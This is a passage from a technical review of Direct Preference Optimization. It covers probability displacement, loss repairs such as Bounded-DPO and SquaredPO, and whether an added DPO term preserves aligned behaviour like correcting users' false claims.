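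The refusal experiment shows the opposite pattern. The pairs that did harm were on-policy, whereas a human-labelled set of answers from many other models caused no displacement and no loss of refusals. The explanation is probably how much the two answers in each pair differed. Yan and colleagues removed problems on which all eight answers were good or all were bad, so most of their pairs should contrast a better solution with a worse one. Most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contrasted two refusals.

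### Long training

Yan and colleagues also built a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, and trained it for 500 passes. At first the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, as intended. Later the chosen responses also lost probability, and responses outside the data gained it. The chosen responses declined least when they and the rejected responses both started out fairly likely.

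They warn that this setup exaggerates the effect, since developers typically make only one pass through the data. But individual tokens recur far more often than whole responses, so a single pass can still change the same token's probability many times. In their real runs, the DPO model could distinguish every chosen response in the training data from the rejected one by the second pass, while its accuracy on held-out pairs had almost stopped improving. Chen and colleagues' Pythia runs also suggest that stopping early prevents much of the harm, since the win rate started to fall after the weights had moved a certain distance.

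### Improbable rejected responses

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that rejected responses made better training data when the reference model assigned them low probability, the opposite of what we would expect if squeezing were a serious problem in ordinary training. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first on correct programs by GPT-4o and then with one pass of DPO. The chosen responses were further correct programs by GPT-4o. Only the source of the rejected programs changed from run to run, and every rejected program failed at least one test.

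In one experiment, Cai and colleagues had five models each write eight candidate programs per problem. They then built datasets that favoured either the less likely or the more likely candidates, matched on length and on the share of tests passed. For all five source models, the dataset favouring less likely programs produced the better 14B model, by 0.45 to 1.26 percentage points.

These programs were not easy negatives, though, because at most positions the rejected token was still one the model might well have written. Among the candidates from the 1.5B model, the less likely selection averaged a log-probability of −0.49 per token and the more likely one −0.24, or typical token probabilities of about 61% and 79%.

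Training with gibberish as the rejected response is a better test of the squeezing account. Cai and colleagues replaced every rejected program with gibberish of the same length, and the resulting 14B model did as well as one trained only on the chosen programs. An improbable rejected response therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause harm in one pass at a low learning rate, although it may be in longer or more aggressive training.

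### Tasks with one correct answer

Several groups have found that DPO can lower scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. Razin and colleagues classify this as catastrophic displacement because, when only a few responses are correct, probability taken from a correct response will almost certainly go to a wrong one.

Cai and colleagues' results show that a model can improve even when its chosen responses lose probability. After DPO training with rejected programs from six different sources, the 14B model's chosen programs had lost probability in every case, by 7 to 11 nats on average. Four of the six models still wrote correct programs more often than before DPO. The size of the fall had almost no correlation with the improvement (0.02).

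One reason may be that many programs can solve the same coding problem, so the model can still write a working one if GPT-4o's exact program becomes less likely. A fall of 10 nats over a 250-token program is also only 0.04 nats per token on average, and it may be concentrated on a few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that displacement is concentrated on outlier tokens and uses this to help explain why DPO can improve a model's answers despite it. The danger is greater when the answer is a single word or number, because few other responses would be correct.

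### Weight in the gradient and value in the data

*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, by Pan and colleagues (August 2025), seems to contradict the claim that rejected responses dominate. It finds that the quality of the chosen responses often matters more than how strongly the two responses contrast or whether they are on-policy.

But Cho and colleagues' argument concerns how strongly the gradient of the loss changes each probability, whereas Pan and colleagues' finding concerns how much the trained model improves when its training data include better responses. Most of the change in probability can occur in the rejected response even if the model learns very little from it, and the chosen response can still determine which kind of answer the model learns to prefer.

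In Cai and colleagues' experiment, gibberish lost more probability relative to the reference model than the other rejected texts they tested, but it was the least useful as training data. The table shows how the 14B model scored when trained with the same chosen programs and different rejected texts. The score is the percentage of sampled programs that passed the tests on 5,000 new problems.

| Rejected text used for the 14B model | Score |
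|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 60.2 |
| None (further ordinary training on the chosen programs) | 60.9 |
| Gibberish | 60.9 |
| A 3B model's programs, moved to other problems, with their tokens shuffled | 61.7 |
| A 3B model's programs, moved to other problems | 62.0 |
| A 3B model's failed programs | 62.6 |
| Failed programs by the original 14B model | 59.6 |
| Failed programs by the 14B model just before DPO | 58.2 |

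Cai and colleagues held the chosen programs fixed and found that the choice of rejected text changed the score by 4.4 points, so rejected responses clearly matter as data. This doesn't refute Pan and colleagues, because varying the quality of the chosen programs might have changed the score more.

Much of the benefit did not come from correcting particular mistakes. Programs for the wrong problem gave more than half of the gain over gibberish, and shuffled code tokens gave some of it. The differences are small, but both kinds of text beat gibberish at all four model sizes.

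The model's own failed programs did the most damage, although they seem the most relevant mistakes to learn from. Cai and colleagues suggest that these programs are near misses, sharing most of their features with a correct answer. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number differs from a correct one in the respect that matters. A program that fails only when every number is negative has the main idea right, so pairing it with a correct program doesn't train the model to prefer the largest number to the smallest.

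This resembles Razin and colleagues' finding about similar pairs, but the 14B model's answers apparently became more varied, whereas squeezing would have made them less varied. After DPO on its own latest failures, the model's average score fell by 2 points, yet the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 72.4% to 73.7%.

The advantage of using smaller models' mistakes was less consistent in mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 72B model scored 91.8% with its own wrong answers as rejected responses, and slightly lower with rejected answers from three of the four smaller Qwen models.

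## Whether losses that remove the flaws give better models

If either flaw does real harm, a loss without it should produce a better model. Several groups have tested this by changing the DPO loss and comparing the resulting models with ones trained with ordinary DPO. Most of the losses in this section are designed to stop chosen responses from losing probability, while HyPO and Yang and colleagues' constrained objective are designed to reverse more preferences.

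### Three ways to hold up the chosen response

In the formulas below, r⁺ and r⁻ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so the margin is r⁺ − r⁻.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model:

DPO-Positive loss = −log σ( r⁺ − r⁻ − κ · max(0, −r⁺) )

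When the chosen response is at or above its reference probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Below that level, each nat of log-probability the chosen response loses counts 1 + κ times, where κ is usually 5. Unlike DPO, this loss can increase when the probabilities of both responses fall by the same factor. With β at 0.1, cutting both to a tenth of their reference values raises the loss from 0.693 to 1.43.

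The penalty discourages a fall in the chosen response's probability but doesn't rule it out. With κ at 5, the loss still goes down if the rejected response loses more than six nats of log-probability for every nat the chosen one loses. Once the chosen response's probability is above the reference level, the penalty does nothing to raise it further. In Cho and colleagues' toy task, DPO-Positive kept the probabilities of the chosen responses from falling but hardly raised them.

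A second repair adds ordinary training on the chosen responses:

DPO loss − η · log π(y⁺|x)

This likelihood term keeps pushing up the chosen response's probability until it reaches 1, well past the reference level. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while η stays constant, so the likelihood term gradually comes to dominate the gradient. Cho and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.1 and η at 1, the likelihood term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does.

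That ratio depends on how the developer handles length. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), among the first papers to use the likelihood term, divides it by the number of tokens in the response. For a 200-token response, DPO's pull then starts out ten times as strong as the likelihood term's and stays stronger until the margin passes about 3.

Cho and colleagues' own repair, Bounded-DPO, replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the trained and reference models:

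Bounded-DPO loss = −log σ( r⁺ − β log [ π_mix(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

π_mix(y⁻|x) = μ · π(y⁻|x) + (1 − μ) · π₀(y⁻|x)

Setting μ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. For smaller values, the mixture can't fall below (1 − μ) times the reference probability, which limits how much the loss can be reduced by making the rejected response less probable. With μ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero lowers the loss from 0.693 to only 0.659. Reducing it further requires making the chosen response more probable.

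The mixture also puts a floor under the chosen response. Cho and colleagues prove that if every training step lowers the loss, then

π(y⁺|x) ≥ (1 − μ) · π₀(y⁺|x)

With μ at 0.5, the chosen response provably loses at most half its probability if the dataset has a single pair. In ordinary training, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, as it did on the hardest pairs in Chen and colleagues' runs, and this floor isn't guaranteed for those pairs. Where the floor does apply, it is strict, because halving a probability lowers the log-probability by only 0.69 nats, far less than the falls that proved harmless in most of Cai and colleagues' coding runs.

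Cho and colleagues justify the mixture partly as protection against exploding gradients, but the gradient with respect to the model's parameters doesn't explode. A better argument is that Bounded-DPO soon stops pushing down responses that are already improbable, which is the kind of update that causes squeezing. When μ is 0.5, its gradient with respect to the rejected response's log-probability starts at half the size of the gradient for the chosen response. The ratio drops to 9% once the rejected response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability.

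### Benchmark results for these repairs

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval. They also trained the smaller model on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Loss | IFEval total, 0.5B | IFEval total, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
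| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO (μ = 0.5) | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO has the highest score in every column. Each of the other two repairs beat DPO twice and lost to it once.

The differences are small, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. On the strictest IFEval measure, the 7B model trained with Bounded-DPO succeeded on 14 more of the 541 prompts than the one trained with DPO. On GSM8K, it solved 33 more of the 1,319 problems. Choosing different test questions or repeating the training run could produce differences of this size by chance.

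Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B five times with each of 20 losses, including DPO, to measure the variation between runs, and tested the models on GSM8K. DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. DPO-Positive averaged 53.6%, a difference in the same direction as Cho and colleagues found on that test. But Li concludes that no variant significantly beats DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons.

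This is weak evidence that the variants are no better. With five runs each and this much spread, DPO-Positive would have needed a lead of more than five points to pass the corrected test, so its lead of 3.9 could be real. Li also reports that, because of a software fault, many runs did not use their random seed. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with identical loss values, so it is unclear what the spread in their scores measures.

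Pang and colleagues reported a much larger gain from the likelihood term. They had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, then paired correct solutions with wrong ones. Training on these pairs raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8% with DPO alone and to 73.1% with DPO plus the likelihood term. Adding the term also made the probability of the chosen solutions rise during training instead of fall.

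Extra training on correct solutions doesn't fully explain this gain. Ordinary training on only the chosen solutions reached 65.2%, and DPO after such training reached 60.3%. Adding the likelihood term to that DPO run again gave 73.1%. Pang and colleagues say only that the difference in the chosen solutions' probabilities may help explain the result. The result is still the best evidence that preventing the fall in these probabilities can matter, but it comes from mathematics, where Razin and colleagues expect displacement to do the most harm.

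The same repairs helped much less on another mathematical task. In *LOOKALIKE*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to write plausible wrong options for multiple-choice questions and to describe the student errors behind them. The scores below are for pairs built from teachers' own options and descriptions.

| Training | Wrong options | Error descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 54.0 |
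| DPO-Positive | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 49.1 | 52.4 |
| Ordinary training and DPO in alternate passes | 51.4 | 57.0 |

The last two rows combine the same two kinds of training, but alternating between them worked better than adding their losses. On a second set of pairs, which used the model's own mistakes as rejected responses, both repairs gave small gains on both tasks, and alternating again worked best.

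### FocalPO and the value of reversal

Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects wrong rankings led Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, to put less effort into difficult pairs instead of more. Their loss multiplies the DPO loss by a small power of p, the preference probability that the margin implies:

FocalPO loss = −p^γ · log p, where p = σ(m)

They set γ to 0.05, which makes the change mild. By this formula, a pair gets 73% of the gradient it would get from DPO at a margin of −3, 93% at a margin of 0, and over 99% at a margin of 3.

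Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted score of 54.7 on AlpacaEval 2 with FocalPO and 48.2 with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, it scored 34.6 with FocalPO and 33.1 with DPO. Mistral 7B also did better with FocalPO, by 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.7 on Arena-Hard. When Liu, Yu and colleagues instead shifted weight towards pairs with a low p, the model did worse than with DPO.

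FocalPO doesn't test whether reversing preferences is worth the effort, although these results seem to suggest that it isn't. FocalPO sorts pairs by margin, and every margin is 0 at the start of training, so it gives a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly by 50 nats the same weight as one it ranks correctly. Once the margin on the wrongly ranked pair is positive, FocalPO treats the pair as correctly ranked, even if the rejected response is still far more probable. Liu, Yu and colleagues don't report how many preferences reversed.

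FocalPO gives less weight to pairs on which training has moved the model in the wrong direction. This can happen when a label is mistaken or conflicts with the rest of the data, and many of Chen and colleagues' hard pairs had doubtful labels. FocalPO's gains therefore suggest, at most, that giving such pairs less weight helps, which is compatible with HyPO's gains in both rankings and answers.

There are also reasons to doubt the size of the gains. A rise of 6.5 points on AlpacaEval is surprising for such a small change to the gradient, and the Llama model scored lower on GSM8K with FocalPO than with DPO (72.6 against 75.4). In Li's runs, FocalPO averaged 47.0% against DPO's 49.8%, a difference within the noise. The test of the opposite weighting was also uneven, because it used an exponent of 1 instead of 0.05, which changed the loss far more.

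### Displacement-resistant losses

To limit displacement, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, presented at ICLR 2026, replaces DPO's function t log t, where t is π/π₀, with one whose minimum is not below 1. The new loss, SquaredPO, uses ½(log t)², which has its minimum exactly at 1:

SquaredPO loss = −log σ( β · (log t⁺)/t⁺ − β · (log t⁻)/t⁻ )

Here t⁺ and t⁻ are the values of t for the chosen and rejected responses. The formula is DPO with β divided by t, so a response whose probability falls has a larger effective β. A tenfold fall in the chosen response's probability reduces the margin by ten times as much as it does in DPO.

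The same division applies to the rejected response. At β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, cutting the rejected response's probability to a hundredth lowers the SquaredPO loss to 0.01 but leaves the DPO loss at 0.670. Raising the chosen response's probability can add at most 0.0037 to the SquaredPO margin, because (log t)/t peaks when t is about 2.7.

SquaredPO therefore depends on the rejected response even more than DPO does. It probably limits displacement because a modest fall in the rejected response's probability brings the loss close to its minimum, where the gradient is small. If so, dominance by rejected responses and displacement are separate problems, and a loss can reduce one while increasing the other. SquaredPO's loss also stays the same when both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, because the changes in its two terms cancel.

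In the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on summaries of Reddit posts for up to four passes. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

DPO got much worse with long training and SquaredPO did not. But an unchanged model would score 50% in every row, so SquaredPO mostly avoided damage without improving the summaries much. A developer could do at least as well by stopping DPO after one pass.

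Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of those whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later pass with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. After one pass, the two losses gave nearly the same results on general chat tests, with length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores of 29.2 for SquaredPO and 29.6 for DPO. The smaller drop in probability brought no measurable benefit in short training, although *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO.

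### Why a gain doesn't identify its cause

A higher benchmark score shows only that a new loss, with particular settings, did better on a particular task. The improvement may not come from removing the named flaw, because every repair changes other things as well. For example, the likelihood term adds training on good answers, and Bounded-DPO changes how far the model moves at a given learning rate.

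Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested a dense grid of settings and found that DPO's performance depends strongly on choices such as the learning rate and β. The settings with the lowest validation loss corresponded only weakly to those with the best benchmark scores. A new loss can therefore beat DPO simply because the chosen settings suit it better.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by tuning each method separately, with at least six values of β and four learning rates. After tuning, the alternatives did about as well as DPO or worse. Some of them directly control the absolute probabilities that DPO doesn't constrain. For example, Cal-DPO adds terms that pull log t⁺ towards 1/(2β) and log t⁻ towards −1/(2β). These results are good evidence that controlling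 absolute probabilities doesn't by itself improve general chat or summarisation, although the comparison didn't include DPO-Positive or Bounded-DPO.

A more direct test would vary the strength of a repair and check whether the score rises as the flaw shrinks. Cho and colleagues did part of this by varying μ. Bounded-DPO beat DPO at every value they tried, with the best overall results at 0.5. They didn't report whether the chosen responses gained most at the values that scored best. Cai and colleagues' coding runs allowed such a comparison and showed almost no correlation.

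A repair that fails to raise scores is also hard to interpret. The displacement may have been benign in Razin and colleagues' sense, or the repair may have prevented real harm but introduced another problem, such as overfitting to the chosen responses.

### Distance from the reference model

The modified losses also differ in how far they let the model move from its reference. In Cho and colleagues' run of 100 passes, Bounded-DPO stayed closest to the reference, followed by DPO-Positive, with a KL divergence of 240. DPO moved much further, with or without the likelihood term.

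The likelihood term moves the model away from the reference because it keeps raising the chosen response's probability even after it exceeds the reference probability. DPO-Positive's penalty applies only when the chosen response's probability is below that level, and pushes it back up, but the loss still rewards lowering the rejected response's probability without limit. Bounded-DPO limits this reward, but its ideal optimum gives the chosen response a probability of 1, so it does not protect against drift if training continues long enough.

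SquaredPO restrains both responses. Its loss starts to rise if the chosen response becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Once the rejected response's probability has fallen a hundredfold, lowering it further barely reduces the loss. FocalPO places no limit on either response. It gives some pairs less weight, but its loss, like DPO's, keeps falling as the margin grows.

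## The argument that the flaws are harmless in an added DPO term

Suppose a developer has a model that corrects users' mistakes, and trains it on customer-service transcripts where the agents rarely contradict anyone. The model may learn to agree with false claims in all contexts. To prevent this, the developer adds a DPO loss on pairs where the chosen response corrects a false claim and the rejected one accepts it. Training then minimises the task loss plus λ times the DPO loss.

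The argument that DPO's two flaws can be ignored in an added term assumes that the reference model already ranks the alignment pairs correctly, so no preference needs reversing. It also assumes that the rejected responses are examples of bad behaviour, so the developer wants them suppressed. Finally, it assumes that the DPO term keeps the model near its reference, which would limit side effects.

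This argument is a reconstruction, but researchers who use DPO in this way have stated parts of it. In *φ-DPO*, Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026) train image-and-text models on a series of tasks, using the model from the previous task as the reference. They write that "DPO implicitly controls catastrophic forgetting", which is the loss of old abilities during new training. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) uses the same sum of losses as the developer above, with λ at 0.1, and includes a frozen copy of the initial model "to prevent the model from drifting too far". Kolář also argues that if the initial model is ethical, the trained model will be too, "by induction". Neither paper answers the two criticisms.

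### Pairs the reference already ranks correctly

Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference ranks a pair correctly and the DPO loss on the pair is at most 0.6, the trained model also ranks it correctly. A limit of 0.693 works too, because at or below that loss the chosen response's lead over the rejected one is at least as large as it was under the reference. The loss can go higher without changing the order if the reference's lead is large. With β at 0.1 and a lead of 10 nats in log-probability, the loss can rise from 0.693 to 1.313 before the order changes. With a lead of 1 nat, it can rise only to 0.744.

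The average loss is also more informative here than it is when the goal is to reverse preferences. If every pair starts in the right order and the average loss ends at 0.1, at most 14% of pairs can have a loss above 0.693, so the model has kept the right order on at least 86% of pairs.

Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly have no such protection, because the loss on them can fall while the trained model still ranks them wrongly. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction" and argue that the reference is a useful anchor only where it agrees with the label. Their loss, HyPO, is identical to DPO on pairs the reference ranks correctly, so a developer whose reference ranks every pair correctly gains nothing by switching to it.

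General preference datasets don't meet this condition. When Chen and colleagues gave several models ordinary training on the chosen responses, ranking accuracy didn't rise significantly. Such training gives the model no information about which of two responses is better, so a developer can't assume that a model trained on good answers will rank them above bad ones.

Alignment pairs are easier to control, because the developer can check before training whether the reference model ranks each chosen response above the rejected one. But a model can behave well and still fail this check. Suppose the chosen response is a careful correction with a log-probability of −80, and the rejected response is "Yes, that's right", with a log-probability of −12. The reference model ranks the pair wrongly by 68 nats, yet it gives the rejected response only about 6 times in a million. Most of its answers are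 corrections worded differently, each with a tiny probability.

The premise is therefore stricter than the argument needs. Training keeps a preference as long as it doesn't shift the ratio towards the rejected response, which means the margin must be zero or more. Reward accuracy is a reasonable measure of whether a model has kept the preferences it had, though a poor measure of whether DPO has taught it to rank responses correctly. A wrong ranking still matters when the model often gives the rejected response.

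Training may also cause less forgetting when the reference model already ranks the two responses correctly. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that reversing a strong preference in the reference model requires a large change in the parameters, which causes forgetting. It adds that a large difference in length between the two responses makes the update larger without adding information about the preference. But the large change from reversing a preference occurs only if training continues until the order reverses, and training usually stops earlier.

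Pairs that start in the correct order can end up in the wrong one. This happened to some pairs in the runs by Chen and colleagues, where DPO was the only loss, and an added task loss is another source of such changes.

### Suppressing bad responses

Kolář gives the best support for the premise about rejected responses. During training, the model judges whether its own answers are ethical. An answer that fails becomes the rejected response in a new pair, and the model writes an ethical alternative as the chosen one. Kolář reports that ordinary training alone, without negative examples, failed to steer the model, and calls the negative examples critical.

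These rejected responses are ones the model had just given, so suppressing them changes what users see. But in a well-behaved model that has not yet drifted, the bad response may already be very unlikely. Suppressing it further then achieves little and risks the squeezing effect.

The two premises are therefore in tension, because the more strongly the reference prefers the chosen response, the safer the ranking is, but the less there is to gain from lowering the probability of the rejected one. Kolář's method avoids this by collecting pairs as the bad behaviour appears. It also keeps every old misaligned answer in the training data, including those that may have become improbable, although Kolář thinks this may not be necessary.

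DPO can also suppress responses far more than preservation requires. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 180 steps with a length-normalised DPO loss and a likelihood term on the chosen responses. The chosen responses stayed close to their reference probabilities, but the rejected ones became about 1.2 million times less likely per token. With β at 0.5, this corresponds to a margin of about 7 and a DPO loss of about 0.0009. DPO was the main objective in this run, but the loss from an added DPO term on alignment pairs also keeps falling as the margin widens.

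Whether such suppression does harm depends on what the rejected response has in common with good behaviour, as Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment showed. Training on pairs that contrast a refusal with compliance is safer than training on pairs of two refusals.

### How the pull changes as the model drifts

The DPO loss falls by βσ(−m) for each nat that the log-ratio moves towards the chosen response. This is the DPO term's pull on a pair before multiplying by λ, and it can never exceed β. With β at 0.1, the pull is 0.05 at the reference. If the task moves the pair 20 nats towards the rejected response, the pull rises to 0.088. If the pair moves 20 nats the other way, the pull falls to 0.012 but still points towards the chosen response.

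We can easily compare this with other penalties on a prompt with only two possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives the good answer 90% of the time. The IPO loss below has the form (m − 1)², the earlier version rescaled to use the same β. The KL column uses KL(reference ‖ model), which averages over the reference model's answers. Positive numbers are pulls towards the good answer, and negative numbers are pulls away from it.

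| Drift from the reference | Probability of the good answer | DPO | IPO | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nats towards the bad answer | about 0% | 0.088 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| 2.2 nats towards the bad answer | 50% | 0.055 | 0.244 | 0.400 |
| None | 90% | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2.2 nats towards the good answer | 98.8% | 0.045 | 0.156 | −0.088 |
| 20 nats towards the good answer | about 100% | 0.012 | −0.200 | −0.100 |

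The KL penalty exerts no force at the reference and opposes movement away from it in either direction. IPO pulls the model towards a fixed target, which is 10 nats beyond the reference at this β, and pulls it back if it overshoots. DPO always pulls the model towards the good answer.

A developer can rescale any penalty through λ, so how the numbers change within a column matters more than how their sizes compare across columns. On short answers, the DPO pull is almost constant over the range that matters most, rising only from 0.050 to 0.055 as the probability of the good answer falls from 90% to 50%.

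This makes the result very sensitive to the strength of the task's own push. Suppose the task loss pushes the model towards the bad answer by a constant amount per nat. The model settles where this push equals λβσ(−m). The table shows the probability of the good answer at that point for two settings with the same maximum pull, λβ = 0.1:

| Task's push | β = 0.1, λ = 1 | β = 1, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
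| 0.03 | 99.998% | 95.5% |
| 0.07 | 0.2% | 79.4% |
| 0.12 | Keeps falling | Keeps falling |

With β at 0.1, a moderate increase in the task's push changes the model from almost always giving the good answer to almost never giving it. With β at 1, the rate of good answers stays much closer to 90%. At either value, the term cannot balance a push above λβ. Real task gradients change during training and often shrink as the model learns the task, so the drop may be less sudden in practice. But the calculation suggests that a developer who wants to preserve the model's behaviour should use a larger β than the 0.1 or 0.01 common in preference training.

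With a KL penalty of weight 1, the model would settle at 87%, 83% and 78% in the three rows. It always loses some of the good behaviour, because the penalty's gradient is zero until the model has moved. Increasing the penalty's weight brings the model closer to 90%, whereas increasing λ in the DPO term takes it further above 90%.

The direction of the KL divergence matters too. KL(model ‖ reference), the version used in RLHF, also has no pull at the reference. After a 20-nat drift towards the bad answer, its pull is still only about 0.0000004, because it averages over the trained model's answers, which almost never include the good one. It is therefore better at preventing a drift than at reversing one.

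### What theory says about regularisation from fixed data

DPO and IPO are offline losses, meaning that they use a fixed set of responses instead of sampling new ones from the model. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, examined how such losses regularise a model by expanding them around the reference, where m = 0. For DPO, the expansion is

DPO loss ≈ 0.693 − m/2 + m²/8

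The term −m/2 rewards a larger margin. The term m²/8 resembles a regulariser because it penalises any change in the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Together they make DPO look like IPO with a target of m = 2, or 20 nats when β is 0.1, so even in this approximation the best model isn't the reference.

The approximation also fails before the penalty takes over. Beyond m = 2, the quadratic rises again, but the true DPO loss keeps falling. Tang and colleagues still call DPO's fading gradient a form of regularisation. This is reasonable if training is short, because the model moves more slowly as the margin grows, but the fading gradient doesn't pull the model back towards the reference model.

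They illustrate the difference with three responses that start out equally likely and are always ranked in the same order. With β at 1, DPO trains the model until it gives only the best response, while IPO leaves some probability on the others. Alignment pairs are often just as consistent, since the developer always labels the same kind of behaviour as better.

A developer who wants only the squared penalty's effect could include every pair twice, once in each order. The average loss is then lowest at m = 0. With β at 0.1, a drift of 20 nats in either direction produces a pull of 0.038 back towards the reference. This would keep the ratio between the two responses near its reference value but would no longer promote good behaviour.

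KL regularisation and this squared penalty cover different responses. Tang and colleagues prove that the gradient of KL(model ‖ reference) equals the gradient of the squared penalty ½(m/β)² if both responses in each pair are fresh samples from the model being trained. With a fixed dataset, the penalty applies only to the responses in the data. Tang and colleagues give a numerical example, built from bell-shaped distributions, in which the squared penalty has low points far from the reference, so training that reduces the penalty can increase the KL divergence.

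They also tracked the squared penalty and the KL divergence in a language model learning to summarise. With a large β, the model stayed near its reference, and the two quantities rose and fell together. With a small β, they were much less closely related. Even in the region where they moved together, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 while the squared penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3. Keeping the penalty small was therefore only a rough way to limit the divergence.

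*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) concludes that offline regularisation is only a local approximation to a KL penalty. The paper compares the gradient directions of the squared penalty and the KL divergence in an example with four possible responses. They agreed closely when β was large. As β fell towards 0.05 and the model moved further from the reference model, the agreement dropped quickly and could turn negative, in which case a gradient step to reduce the squared penalty would increase the KL divergence.

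Their explanation of why this happens is less convincing. For responses sampled from the reference, they write the gradient of the squared penalty as

2 · average(h·g) + 2 · KL(π₀ ‖ π) · average(g)

where h is log(π/π₀) for a response and g is the gradient of its log-probability. They argue that the second part pushes down both the chosen and the rejected responses. But the average of h is −KL(π₀ ‖ π), so the first part tends to push the same responses up. If every response in the data has lost probability by the same factor, the two parts cancel exactly. The penalty doesn't actively cause such a shift, but it doesn't resist one either.

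Nguyen and colleagues propose multiplying the loss on each pair by π/π₀ for the chosen response times π/π₀ for the rejected one, up to a cap. This weights the pairs as if the trained model had generated them. It suits preference training, where responses that the model no longer gives matter less, but it could work against preserving alignment. If the task makes both responses ten times less likely, the weight falls to 0.01, and the alignment term almost disappears just when the model has moved away from π₀.

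### Two bounds that don't show closeness

Truong and colleagues offer a more direct argument that DPO prevents forgetting. They state two bounds, in which C₁ and C₂ are constants:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) ≥ (0.693 − DPO loss)² / C₁

KL(π₀ ‖ π) ≤ C₂ · DPO loss

The lower bound is zero at the starting loss of 0.693 and grows as the loss falls, so a small DPO loss means that the model must have moved away from the reference. This is the opposite of the argument's interpretation, which is that a small loss keeps the model close to the reference.

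The upper bound would support the claim, but it can't hold for every model. When the probabilities of both responses fall by the same factor, the DPO loss stays at 0.693 while the KL divergence can grow without limit. The two bounds also conflict as the loss approaches zero, where the lower bound requires a divergence of at least 0.48/C₁ and the upper bound requires one close to zero. Both can hold only if something else already limits how far the model moves, and then that limit prevents forgetting rather than the DPO loss.

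### Leaving good behaviour unchanged

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) examines whether a loss like DPO's can improve a model on prompts it handles badly while leaving it unchanged on prompts it handles well. The paper calls a model ideal on a prompt if its probabilities match people's preferences. For example, if 75% of raters prefer one response to another, the ideal model is three times as likely to produce the preferred response as the other.

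They prove that, under mild assumptions, if the model that minimises a loss from a broad family including DPO and IPO is closer to the ideal on prompts where the reference does badly, it must be further from the ideal on prompts where the reference was already ideal. This happens because these losses treat every prompt the same way, starting from the same reference.

The change can be large at DPO's ideal optimum. Suppose the reference already gives the chosen response three times the probability of the rejected one, matching the 75% of raters who prefer it. With β at 0.1, the optimum multiplies this ratio by 3¹⁰, making the chosen response 177,147 times as probable as the rejected one. A developer who always wants the chosen behaviour may welcome this, but the loss has then strengthened the preference instead of preserving it.

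Hu and colleagues also show that the ideal DPO model approaches the reference as β grows, if every response in the comparison has some chance of being preferred. Alignment pairs with only one possible label don't meet this condition, so for them a larger β only makes the model move less before the gradient fades. These results describe the minimum of the DPO loss alone. When DPO is added to a task loss, the task loss also affects where the model ends up.

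### Preserving a preference or a whole distribution

The argument for ignoring the two flaws holds if the aim is to preserve a preference between two recognisable kinds of response. A DPO term can keep a model correcting false claims more often than it accepts them, provided the pairs clearly contrast these two behaviours and the task's push stays below λβ. Unreversed preferences then matter little. Dominance by rejected responses can even help, because it makes the bad behaviour less likely.

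The argument fails if the aim is to preserve the model's whole distribution of answers, including its tone, its variety and its behaviour on anything outside the pairs. For example, training on the task could teach the model to change the subject whenever a user makes a false claim, and the DPO loss would not rise as long as the corrections and acceptances in the pairs became less likely by the same factor.

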